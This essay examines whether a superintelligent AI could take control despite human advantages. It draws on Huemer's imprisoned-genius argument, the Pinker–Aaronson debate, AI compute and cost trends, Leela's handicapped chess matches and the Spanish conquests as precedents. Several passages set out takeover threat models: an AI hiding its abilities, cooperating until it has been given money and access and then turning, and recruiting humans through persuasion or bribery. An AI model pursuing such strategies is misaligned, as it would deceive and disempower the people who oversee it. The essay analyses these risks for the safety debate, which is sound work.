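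Real prisoners also get out with other people's help. The Mexican drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán escaped from one high-security prison in 2001 with help from staff, and from another in 2015 through a tunnel that his associates dug to his shower. Neither escape required genius. Guzmán had money and a loyal organisation outside, which Kaczynski lacked. The United States later put Guzmán in the Colorado prison where Kaczynski had spent more than twenty years, and nobody has escaped from it.

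Huemer is right that people can build a secure cell. But prisoners in that Colorado prison spend most of the day alone and can do almost nothing for anyone outside. An AI under the same conditions might be safe, but it would be nearly useless, and companies build AI to be useful. A closer analogy would be a prison that hires out its cleverest inmates as accountants and gives them telephones so they can work faster. Whether Einstein stayed in that prison would depend on how much the warden earned from his work.

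The guard in Huemer's story also knows who the prisoner is. Kaczynski was dangerous mainly before people knew he was the Unabomber. If an AI's developers didn't realise that it meant harm, they would have little reason to keep it confined.

### An Einstein on every blade

MIRI says the *Gilligan's Island* argument has things backwards. It says we should picture the AI as an Einstein on each blade, a thin computer that slots into a rack with many others, rather than as one colossal Einstein. A single rack would hold several villages of Einsteins. If one learned something, the rest could know it almost at once. Nobody would need to recruit or train new ones, only copy the code onto more hardware.

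MIRI also answers Cegłowski's argument that any intelligent being needs a long childhood. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years will see 100,000 patients, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service sees in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from one year of the health service's data would therefore get about 50,000 years' worth of medical experience. The arithmetic is right, but the record of a visit contains much less information than the doctor got from seeing and touching the patient.

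Kaczynski worked alone, which limited what he could do, and investigators still caught him because his brother recognised the style of a manifesto that Kaczynski had insisted on publishing. Bigger conspiracies can do more, but they have more members who might talk, a problem that has ruined many human plots. A thousand copies of a malevolent AI might avoid this problem because they might all share a goal from the start. Copying also helps developers, who can put one copy through thousands of tests that they could never try on a human suspect. Whatever they learn about that copy probably applies to the rest.

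The villages of Einsteins are a good answer to the claim that a *lone* genius achieves little, but not to the example of Intel's chip designers on the island. The designers were already a group. They lacked equipment and suppliers, and adding more designers wouldn't help. Whether the rack has the same problem depends on what it can reach. An AI that can order goods and hire people can use the world's factories, as long as nobody cancels its orders.

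### Einstein a thousand times faster

The fullest discussion of a faster Einstein began as an argument about definitions. The psychologist Steven Pinker had written that "general intelligence" is meaningless. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. In his view, there are therefore as many intelligences as goals and environments, and engineers will only ever produce "better and better gadgets". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, admitted he couldn't define superintelligence but said he could describe something nearly everyone would call superintelligence.

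Aaronson's example is an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. If the mind is a kind of computation, a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein's brain could do this in principle. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would have the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his best. Aaronson then adds sped-up versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He expects them to become the world's leading intellectual force so quickly that humans would have little left to do except understand their ideas and carry them out. He grants that their power over the physical world would still be limited, so they might dominate every university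 while remaining confined, as in Huemer's cell.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, which Pinker considers neither prescient nor practicable. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons unless it submitted to such a government. Thinking faster would only have led Russell to this conclusion sooner, and his idea was harmless largely because he had no means of carrying it out. Pinker is right that brilliance in one field often doesn't carry over to another, but a system that was superb at biology and foolish about politics could be more dangerous than one that was good at both.

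Pinker also argued that speed helps little in science. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster makes hardly any difference. Scientists succeed by looking in the tiny region where the true theory is likely to be, which takes quality of thought. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because he had started with a simulated Einstein, who would already have Einstein's talent for looking in the right place, and only then added the speed.

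In a comment below the debate, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that he would expect a sped-up mediocre scientist of 1910, one who rejected relativity and atoms, to produce thousands of mediocre papers. He accepted that a faster Einstein might have produced general relativity within a week or so, but doubted that anyone can say how much more Einstein would have produced. Aaronson conceded that an Einstein with a thousand years to work might not achieve much more than the real one did, though he thought that showing this would take a strong argument.

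*Einstein-Years*, a post by a theoretical physicist who blogs as 4gravitons, supplies some of that argument, using the 76 years Einstein lived as evidence. His great papers came early, and he later posed problems that deepened physicists' understanding of quantum mechanics. But he then spent decades on a unified theory and, as far as the blogger knows, made no useful progress. *Einstein-Years* attributes this to his interests rather than his age. He had the right background, temperament and interests for relativity, but those same interests led him to a theory that wasn't going to work. Einstein would not have found the Standard Model, the current theory of the known particles, even with the century that it took other physicists.

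This is a good argument against a single fast Einstein, but the blogger doesn't think it refutes Aaronson. If engineers could simulate one physicist, they could eventually simulate a community of them, with new minds arriving as the old ones ran out of ideas. This would cost much more, but it would still make Aaronson's kind of superintelligence possible.

### What IQ says about machines

Pinker defends the use of IQ in psychology, so the writer Sarah Constantin asked after the first debate why a machine couldn't have more general intelligence than people, if he already accepts that people differ in it. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he answers that IQ measures differences among humans within the narrow range that humans occupy. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, much as a car with a powerful engine tends to have good suspension too. An overall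 rating can help a car buyer, but Pinker argues that nobody could build a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He adds that a few lines of 1970s code could already beat everyone at some parts of an IQ test, such as recalling strings of digits, without helping to cure cancer.

Pinker is right that it makes no sense to speak of an AI with an IQ of 6,000. But if we can't learn anything about machines from IQ, we can't learn anything about them from Kaczynski's IQ of 167. Huemer's argument works only if high-IQ humans are a fair sample of very intelligent minds, and Pinker's answer is a reason to think that they aren't.

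The narrow range of human intelligence also helps to explain why clever people aren't in charge. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who will score most because nearly all of them are tall, but a toddler still couldn't compete with them. Similarly, differences in intelligence among humans may be small enough for luck, ambition and family money to matter more, but a much bigger difference could still be decisive.

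Pinker and Aaronson disagree about whether a much bigger difference in intelligence is possible. Pinker compares superintelligence to the powers of Superman. Anyone can list those powers and would recognise them on sight, but engineers have had to build separate machines for flight, X-ray vision and great strength. Aaronson replies that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a device that plays music, sends letters and does sums. He suggests that superintelligence could mean exceeding von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He sees no reason to think that evolution got close to the limit, since a human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and our ancestors weren't selected for skill at algebraic number theory.

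Cegłowski doubts that a machine could raise itself to that level. He points out that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at brain surgery, operate on it, and repeat until he is the best surgeon who ever lived. MIRI replies that software differs from brains in this respect, because a system that found a quicker way to do its own arithmetic could install the change and restart. This shows that software can speed itself up, but not that each improvement would make the next one easier to find.

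### Copies times speed

MIRI's copies and Aaronson's speed combine into one number. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a system that reasons as well as a good physicist. Each copy thinks ten times as fast as a person and runs for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a physicist works for 2,000. The company then gets

1,000 × 10 × (8,760 / 2,000) ≈ 44,000 person-years of thinking per year.

If Einstein's working life lasted fifty years, that is almost 900 of them every year.

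The number of copies and their speed are assumptions, but modest ones compared with the hardware that companies own. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* started from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's systems were generating each day. If people think at about 380 words a minute, they think about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and OpenAI's output would equal that of about 80 million people. But GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of a person's programming, so by that measure the output would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

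The estimate is rough, as the width of that range shows, and it covers only tasks that the systems could already do. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. But the 44,000 person-years in the example are less than 1 per cent of the central estimate. If a system could do a physicist's thinking for a similar number of tokens, hardware would not prevent a company from running a village of them.

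The hardware needed is also shrinking. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing power. If the cost kept falling at this rate, the money that buys 44,000 person-years this year would buy about 570,000 next year and more than 7 million the year after.

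The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives a more dramatic example. In January 2025 OpenAI's model o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science, and less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did equally well for four hundredths of a cent. This roughly 725-fold fall is far from typical, since the average trend would give less than 50-fold over 18 months. These prices are also for a level of ability that already exists, so they indicate how quickly an artificial Einstein would become cheap once somebody had built one, but not when that will happen.

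### What the number leaves out

Forty-four thousand person-years of thinking is not 44,000 person-years of science. Like Kelly, Pinker pointed out that experiments take their own time, so making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster. A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. If w is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for the world, and thinking becomes s times faster, then the whole project becomes

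1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

times faster. Suppose that a drug project takes ten years, four of them spent waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the other six years shrink to about two days, but the project still takes four years, so it is only 2.5 times as fast as before. If waiting takes up just 1 per cent of the time, the project becomes about 90 times as fast.

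The physicist Mateus Araújo, another commenter on the debate, notes that the theories behind special relativity were in place by 1862. On that account, a fast enough Einstein could have found it 43 years earlier, without waiting for new experiments. But physicists might have had trouble believing him. They didn't measure the bending of starlight by the sun, the most famous early test of general relativity, until the eclipse of 1919.

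Equipment is another limit. A thousand physicists with one telescope soon have to queue for it. Some of the best uses of extra thinking reduce the need for equipment, for example through better simulations, but the accuracy of a simulation is limited by the measurements it is based on.

Using the number also means treating 1,000 copies of one mind as 1,000 different people. A thousand Einsteins from 1925 might all have pursued the same unified theory. Derex and Boyd's experiment on groups suggested this problem with identical systems, and developers could reduce it by training the copies differently or keeping some of them apart. But copies trained differently might also want different things. The malevolent village would then have the trouble with accomplices that Kaczynski avoided by working alone.

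### The proofs of 2026

AI has come closest to Aaronson's example in mathematics, which needs no laboratory and so involves little waiting. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. In early November a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

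The name refers to the same Aaronson who debated Pinker. In 2022 he wrote that by the end of the decade people would know much more about whether language models could produce original proofs. He also gave "prove the Riemann hypothesis" as an example of a narrow goal for some future AI. The hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI in November 2026.

Pinker was right that the hard part of search is looking in the right tiny region of an enormous space, but at least one AI system has now done this. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. In mathematics it is no longer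 safe to assume that machines will stop at the level of a very good human.

Sceptics can fairly point out that none of this has given the systems any power. People chose the problems, owned the computers, checked the proofs and could have stopped the runs at any time. If brilliance alone were enough to gain control, there should be some sign of it by now. Anyone who believed that a machine would become dangerous as soon as it could outdo the best mathematicians should now be less sure.

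But as far as anyone knows, these systems weren't trying to gain power, any more than Einstein was when he turned down the presidency. They could also check their work in a way that a plotter couldn't. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a system can make many mistakes in private and publish only the success. Nobody has a program that checks whether a plan to deceive a government will work, and the government may notice the first mistake. Great skill at proofs is therefore only modest evidence that a system would be good at taking over, and the fact that these systems didn't take over while working on proofs is only modest evidence that they couldn't.

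Einstein's gift for physics didn't make him a good hacker or salesman, but developers now build general models that do mathematics, write software and hold conversations, so an improvement in one ability often comes with improvements in the others. Pinker expected a separate gadget for each job. The more of these jobs one system can do, the less its owners can rely on it being helpless despite its brilliance, as Einstein might have been in a cell.

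Mathematical results can also give power to people other than those who discovered them. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed unlikely anyone would for many years. Five years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs, whose energy relativity explains, and armies now use number theory to encrypt their messages. The power went to the governments that had the factories, and Einstein and the number theorists got very little of it.

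## Chess with missing pieces: how far skill makes up for a bad start

Huemer backs up his point about the genius in the prison cell with an example from chess. In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, he writes that Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, would almost certainly lose a match to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, but would win every time if AlphaZero had to start without one of its knights. He says a trillion times more computing power wouldn't help, because the program could play perfectly from then on and still lose. He uses this to argue that people's starting advantages over an AI will probably be decisive.

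Anyone can check the claim about chess, though nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence. In a game played at material odds, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. A family of programs built for such games passed a million of them on the free chess site Lichess in December 2025, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Its author, Larry Kaufman, is a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers.

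### How to play without a knight

Until recently the results mostly supported Huemer. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon convincingly won a match against the program Komodo, which started without a knight. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon blames his one loss on an opening blunder that gave the extra piece back almost immediately. *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* (Kaufman, 2024) reports that three other grandmasters each took 67 per cent of the points against another version, Komodo Dragon. The extra knight was clearly enough to win a match, though not every game.

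Ordinary chess programs play badly with a piece missing because they assume the opponent will always find the best reply. When every move loses against the best reply, they pick one that loses slowly instead of setting traps that a perfect opponent would see through. In the discussion that began with Kaufman (2024), *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, the organiser Uri Blass gives the example that an ordinary program will give away a rook to avoid a checkmate that its opponent might have missed.

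*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why a chess program might choose bad moves. A player who chooses at random breaks even in the long run, even against someone who always throws rock. Throwing paper every time beats that opponent, but would lose to anyone who noticed. The odds versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free program developed by volunteers, take this kind of risk. They retreat pieces to avoid exchanges even when that worsens their position, and they choose pawn structures that few people have experience with.

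The first version, from late 2023, was the normal program with a setting that treated the opponent as weaker. During 2024 the volunteers began training special neural networks. One network plays without a piece against another that imitates human players, and the two never swap sides. After between 100,000 and 500,000 games, the first network has learned how to play with a piece missing and which moves people tend to overlook.

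In February 2025 the developers added a new search method. Normally, a program that looks further ahead finds better replies for its opponent, and so it drops traps that a person might have fallen for. With the new method, it keeps basing its choices on the replies a person would be likely to find. *Search-contempt* (April 2025) also presents the method as a way to train ordinary chess programs with less computation.

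Huemer was therefore partly right about computing power. The developers had to limit how far the bots searched, because a longer search tended to find the flaws in the bots' tricks. The bots improved so much mainly because they had a better model of the opponent, a factor Huemer's example leaves out.

### The matches

In the table, 3+2 means the human has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

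| Date | Human side | Leela starts without | Time | Leela–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | a knight | 5+3, then 3+2 and 3+1 | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | a knight | 10+5 at first, mostly 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | a knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | a knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
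| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | a rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | its queen (Xiong lacked a knight) | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games and working out five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens, keep the position simple, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock. He won the first two games so easily that he shortened the time to give the program a better chance. He lost two games, both of them at the faster speeds.

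Liang had almost the same rating as Navara but faced one of the new networks nine months later, and lost heavily. All six of his losses came at 3+2, where he didn't win a game, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He won one of the other four games and drew three. Even with more time, at 15+10, the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman had won only two of 18 unofficial games that autumn, as Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*.

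Benjamin, a former US champion, had advised IBM when its computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He had an hour for each game while Leela answered in a second or two, and he won the match by one point, with two wins, five draws and a loss. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, an online discussion with Blass (2025), Kaufman called the last draw a miracle for Leela, which had been losing. After the first day, the developers raised the program's search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, and it outscored Benjamin over the remaining five games. The longer search may have helped, though five games are too few to tell.

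The next day Caruana, then second in the world rankings, drew one game out of nine at 3+2 and lost the rest. Nakamura won his first game in May but later lost ten in a row. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that other players in the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4 per cent in 80 games without a win. He thought that a time control of 10+5 would be about fair for Nakamura. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) describes Nakamura's return to play Leela without one of its rooks, when the larger handicap made less difference than Nakamura had expected.

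The Jerusalem event was the best test of slow chess, because the players competed for prize money and met at a club, which ruled out cheating. They ranged from good club players to an international master, the title below grandmaster. Leela ran on a home computer and played up to twelve of them at once at blitz speed. It started 31 games without a rook, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of them. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that nobody won with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and that some people lost with scores above 90.

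In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat the Leela bot over 30 games in which the bot started without its queen and the human without a knight. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move, and only Xiong came out ahead, after a losing first day, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). A second challenge, in which Leela starts without either of its knights, opened on 21 March. An international master who had failed in the first challenge had already beaten the bot convincingly in test games at the new handicap.

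Carlsen doesn't appear in any of the project's match reports up to March 2026, so it seems that nobody has tested Huemer's exact example.

### From scores to rating points

Chess ratings use a formula by the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Players with equal ratings expect half the points, and a player rated 400 points higher expects about 91 per cent. The formula also works backwards. Someone who scores a share S of the points has played as if rated

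D = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

points above the opponent.

Leela took 14 of 16 points from Nakamura, so S is 0.875 and D is 400 × log₁₀ 7, or about 338. Without a knight, the program played fast chess as if it were rated 338 points above one of the world's best blitz players. Against Benjamin it took 3.5 of 8 points, which gives a D of about −44. But eight games are too few for a precise estimate. If one of Benjamin's wins had been a loss, D would be about +44.

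The formula also gives a rough idea of how Carlsen would do. The LessWrong discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, originally a blog post, includes Kaufman's March 2025 estimates for games at 5+3. To break even against Leela, a player would need a Lichess blitz rating of about 3200 if it lacked a knight, 3050 if it lacked a rook and 2550 if it lacked its queen. Carlsen's rating was 3131, so he could expect about 40 per cent of the points against Leela without a knight, 61 per cent without a rook and 97 per cent without its queen.

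In slow games, Carlsen would do much better. After Jerusalem, the developers put the break-even point for a missing knight at about 2600 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Carlsen's FIDE rating is around 2840, so he could expect about 80 per cent of the points. He would very probably win a long match, but not every game.

Some people don't think fast games prove anything. The chess programmer Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objects that stupid mistakes are far too easy to make in them. Kaufman replies that a strong grandmaster with three minutes plus one second per move plays about as well as a much weaker master with half an hour, and accepts that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower in long games. In the Jerusalem results, the difference is about 600 points for a missing rook. Extra time helps the side with more pieces because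 that side mainly has to avoid mistakes, and most people make fewer when they can stop and check.

### How much of an advantage is enough?

titotal's blog post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* is the best-known use of material odds in the debate about AI takeover. It responds to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, won nine out of ten games against the chess program Stockfish when it started without its queen. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, the games were about even. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

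titotal's method was to exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a knight or bishop three, an extra queen gives a player 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. Once all the knights and bishops have gone, the count is 27 against 18, which is 50 per cent more. The position is also simpler, so there are fewer ways to go wrong.

Commenters on LessWrong objected that Stockfish doesn't try to exploit a weak opponent. One compared Stockfish to an AI that never sends a dangerous design to a laboratory because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and would see what the design was for. They were right about the chess, since the Leela bot that starts without its queen performs at a rating between 2000 and 2900 on Lichess, depending on the time allowed. titotal's best rating there was 1600, and a player at that level would expect to score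 about 9 per cent of the points even against an opponent rated 2000.

This removes titotal's example but not the conclusion that some handicaps are too big for any amount of skill to overcome. Kaufman says that a strong player who loses with an extra queen has usually made some fairly obvious blunder. For weaker players, Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) offers games in which the bot starts without its queen or either rook. Huemer needs only this general point for his argument about AI, and nobody seriously disputes it. But he also treats it as easy to tell which advantages are big enough. He was confident that a knight was enough ("Ask any chess player"), while even Kaufman, who knows far more about chess handicaps than almost anyone, has said of the limits on the bots that "we keep blowing by what we thought those limits were".

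Huemer's remark about perfect play also rests on an unstated assumption. Players with an extra knight should win if they make no serious mistakes, but Leela can still beat people because they do make them. Human ownership of the power stations and the armies would similarly protect people only if they used these things well for as long as the contest lasted.

It is hard to guess how well people would use their advantages. titotal quotes Kaufman's rule that an advantage is worth less to weaker players. An extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, roughly 600 to a decent club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon give a piece away anyway. One LessWrong commenter thinks humans in the real world are like a four-year-old playing a third game of chess. If so, their advantages wouldn't be worth much. But people have had a lot of practice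 at guarding things and fighting wars, and it isn't obvious that they are closer to the four-year-old than to the master.

Leela's opportunity to practise may be the main reason not to draw too gloomy a lesson from its example. Its developers could generate hundreds of thousands of games against an imitation human, with exact rules and a clear result each time. An AI planning to seize power would have plenty of information about people, but no equally faithful imitation of a government to practise on.

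### What chess leaves out

Long before these matches, the philosopher Whitby (2000) argued that chess is a poor model for an AI takeover because it is a closed world with fixed rules and players who already have a reason to play. The real world differs in ways that sometimes help the weaker side and sometimes the stronger.

Both players in chess can see the whole board, whereas an AI could hide its abilities. titotal accepts that secrets favour the more intelligent side. People can keep secrets too, for instance by testing a system without telling it. But incomplete information also makes luck more important, which helps the weaker side in a single contest. A beginner can win a hand of poker against a professional but won't beat Carlsen at chess.

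Chess pieces never change sides either. At the start, people would have many more potential allies than a rogue AI, and titotal suggests that they might defeat it with the help of a less intelligent AI they could control. This helps humans as long as the helper stays loyal, but an AI good at persuading or bribing people could turn its opponents' pieces into its own, which Leela can't do.

The rules can change as well. Governments can freeze bank accounts, pass emergency laws or order a company to shut down a data centre, which helps people if they notice the danger in time. New technology also changes what each side can do, which probably favours the side that is better at inventing things.

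Physical limits mostly favour humans at first. A chess program doesn't have to protect its own power supply, whereas an AI would need computers that stay in one place and use a lot of electricity. In titotal's words, it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". But chess also makes the faster player wait for the slower one. Benjamin could think for several minutes while Leela did nothing. In a real crisis an AI could keep acting while people held meetings, so the people would be in a position more like Nakamura's at 3+2.

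Finally, people can avoid the contest by deciding not to build a system, and Whitby recommends connecting machines to the world only with good reason. An AI could also delay the contest. Leela has to begin each game with a piece missing, but an AI could cooperate until people had given it money, access and responsibility, and turn against them only when it was no longer behind. Several LessWrong commenters make this objection to titotal. It also applies to Huemer, because he counts the advantages people would have when they first built the AI, and people may have given many of those advantages away by the time they needed them.

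## Cortés and Pizarro: conquest by people no cleverer than their victims

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards. Two years later he captured the capital of an empire of several million people, with an army made up almost entirely of local warriors. The chess analogy leaves out this kind of recruitment, because a player can't win over the opponent's pieces. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor with 168 men. There is no reason to think that either man was more intelligent than the people he conquered. Their success therefore counts against the view, shared by those who cite Einstein in his cell, that a mind of roughly human ability could never take control of a whole society.

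The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples to the view that an AI would need god-like intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He made this argument in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published in February 2020. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described the reasoning behind the opposing view, which is that an AI will start out in a laboratory with very little money. The conquistadors had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and kept fighting each other. Their technology and strategy were better than their enemies', but not *much* better. Kokotajlo concludes only that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, which makes a takeover by a small AI less implausible than some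 people think.

Kokotajlo is not a historian, and his first version relied on encyclopedia articles. After readers objected that he had neglected disease, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He then read three long histories and removed the limit.

### Tenochtitlan, 1519 to 1521

The Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities, led by Tenochtitlan, that collected tribute from hundreds of others and mostly left their rulers in place. Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by Aztec territory, had been at war with the alliance for decades. Its warriors fought Cortés in September 1519, and then its leaders joined him.

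In November the emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan, an island city that may have had 200,000 inhabitants, though some historians think it had far fewer. Cortés wrote that he soon took Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for months. The historians Matthew Restall and Camilla Townsend doubt this. Cortés had sailed without permission, so he had a strong motive to tell the king of Spain that he had already won.

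In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors, but when he got back to the Aztec capital, its people rose against the Spaniards and drove them out. Hundreds of Spaniards died in one night. The rest retreated to Tlaxcala, where Aztec envoys offered peace if the Tlaxcalans would abandon the Spaniards. At least one Tlaxcalan commander wanted to accept, but the other leaders refused.

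Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. The final siege began in May 1521. According to AI Impacts, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The city fell in August, 28 months after Cortés landed on the Mexican coast.

### Cajamarca, 1532

The Inca empire had perhaps ten million people. An epidemic had probably killed its emperor in the 1520s, and two of his sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, then fought a civil war. Atahualpa had just won it when Pizarro reached the town of Cajamarca with 62 horsemen and 106 foot soldiers.

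Atahualpa had tens of thousands of soldiers camped outside the town. On 16 November he came to the main square to meet the Spaniards, with several thousand attendants who carried few weapons. Pizarro's men were hiding in the buildings around the square. They fired their few guns, charged on horseback, killed thousands of people and took Atahualpa prisoner without losing a man. The soldiers outside didn't attack, perhaps because they feared the Spaniards would kill him.

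Atahualpa paid a huge ransom in gold and silver, but the Spaniards executed him in July 1533. They entered the capital, Cuzco, that November, a year after the ambush. Many of Huáscar's supporters welcomed them, and the Huanca, a people the Incas had conquered, supplied food and soldiers. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards didn't conquer the last independent Inca state until 1572.

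The Spanish captured the Inca emperor in an afternoon and the capital in a year, but needed 40 years to conquer the whole country. Restall lists the idea of a quick and complete conquest as one of the myths in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). This weakens Kokotajlo's claim about speed, though perhaps not by much. If an AI had taken over the top of a government, humans could already have lost control of the country's future, even if people in the mountains held out for decades.

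### Guns, steel and experience

The Aztecs also appear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They expect a superintelligence to use technology that people hadn't known was possible, which they say would be "like the Aztecs facing down guns" (quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*).

Guns are a poor example because they did little to defeat the Aztecs. Kokotajlo says the Spaniards fought mostly with swords and that their guns took two minutes to reload. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, which he wrote to test himself against the histories, he expected to rank steel armour first, then horses, steel weapons and guns, but gave this order only a 20 per cent chance of being entirely right. Restall thinks the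 steel sword mattered most. The Aztecs also adapted. Accounts of the siege describe warriors who ran in zigzags to avoid cannon fire and fixed captured swords to long poles for use against horses.

*AI Doomer Doublethink*, from the sceptical newsletter internetofbugs, calls the book's use of the Aztecs an "argument from ignorance" because it relies on their not having understood the danger until too late. The criticism is partly fair, since one people's surprise in 1519 is no evidence that an AI will invent something equally surprising. The example also gets the Aztecs' mistake wrong. Moctezuma had detailed reports of the ships, horses and guns before Cortés reached the capital, but he misjudged what Cortés would do. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example of a very large technological lead, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* mentions. A modern military could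 easily defeat any army of the 1800s. But nobody doubts that, and Cortés is interesting because his lead was much smaller.

Kokotajlo argues that weapons can't fully explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He thinks the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, whereas Atahualpa had apparently never heard of Cortés or Moctezuma.

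This explanation is plausible, but it creates a problem for the analogy. Kokotajlo admits that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, and suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. The conquistadors' success isn't evidence that it would, because they weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered. Humans also have a great deal of experience with coups, frauds and invasions. An AI would know about these only from reading and perhaps from simulations, although the Incas couldn't even read about the conquest of Mexico.

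### Smallpox

Commenters on the AI Impacts post argued that disease explains most of the Spaniards' success. They pointed out that many African states had no better weapons than the Aztecs, yet Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. They attributed this to Africans' existing immunity to European diseases. They also cited an estimate that diseases from Europe and Africa killed 90 to 95 per cent of the native population of the Americas.

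Most of the people in that estimate died in later epidemics, after Tenochtitlan and Cuzco had fallen. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and if they made up almost all of his army, it must have weakened his side nearly as much as the other. Its main effect on the war may have been political, because it killed rulers in many towns and Cortés often helped to choose their successors.

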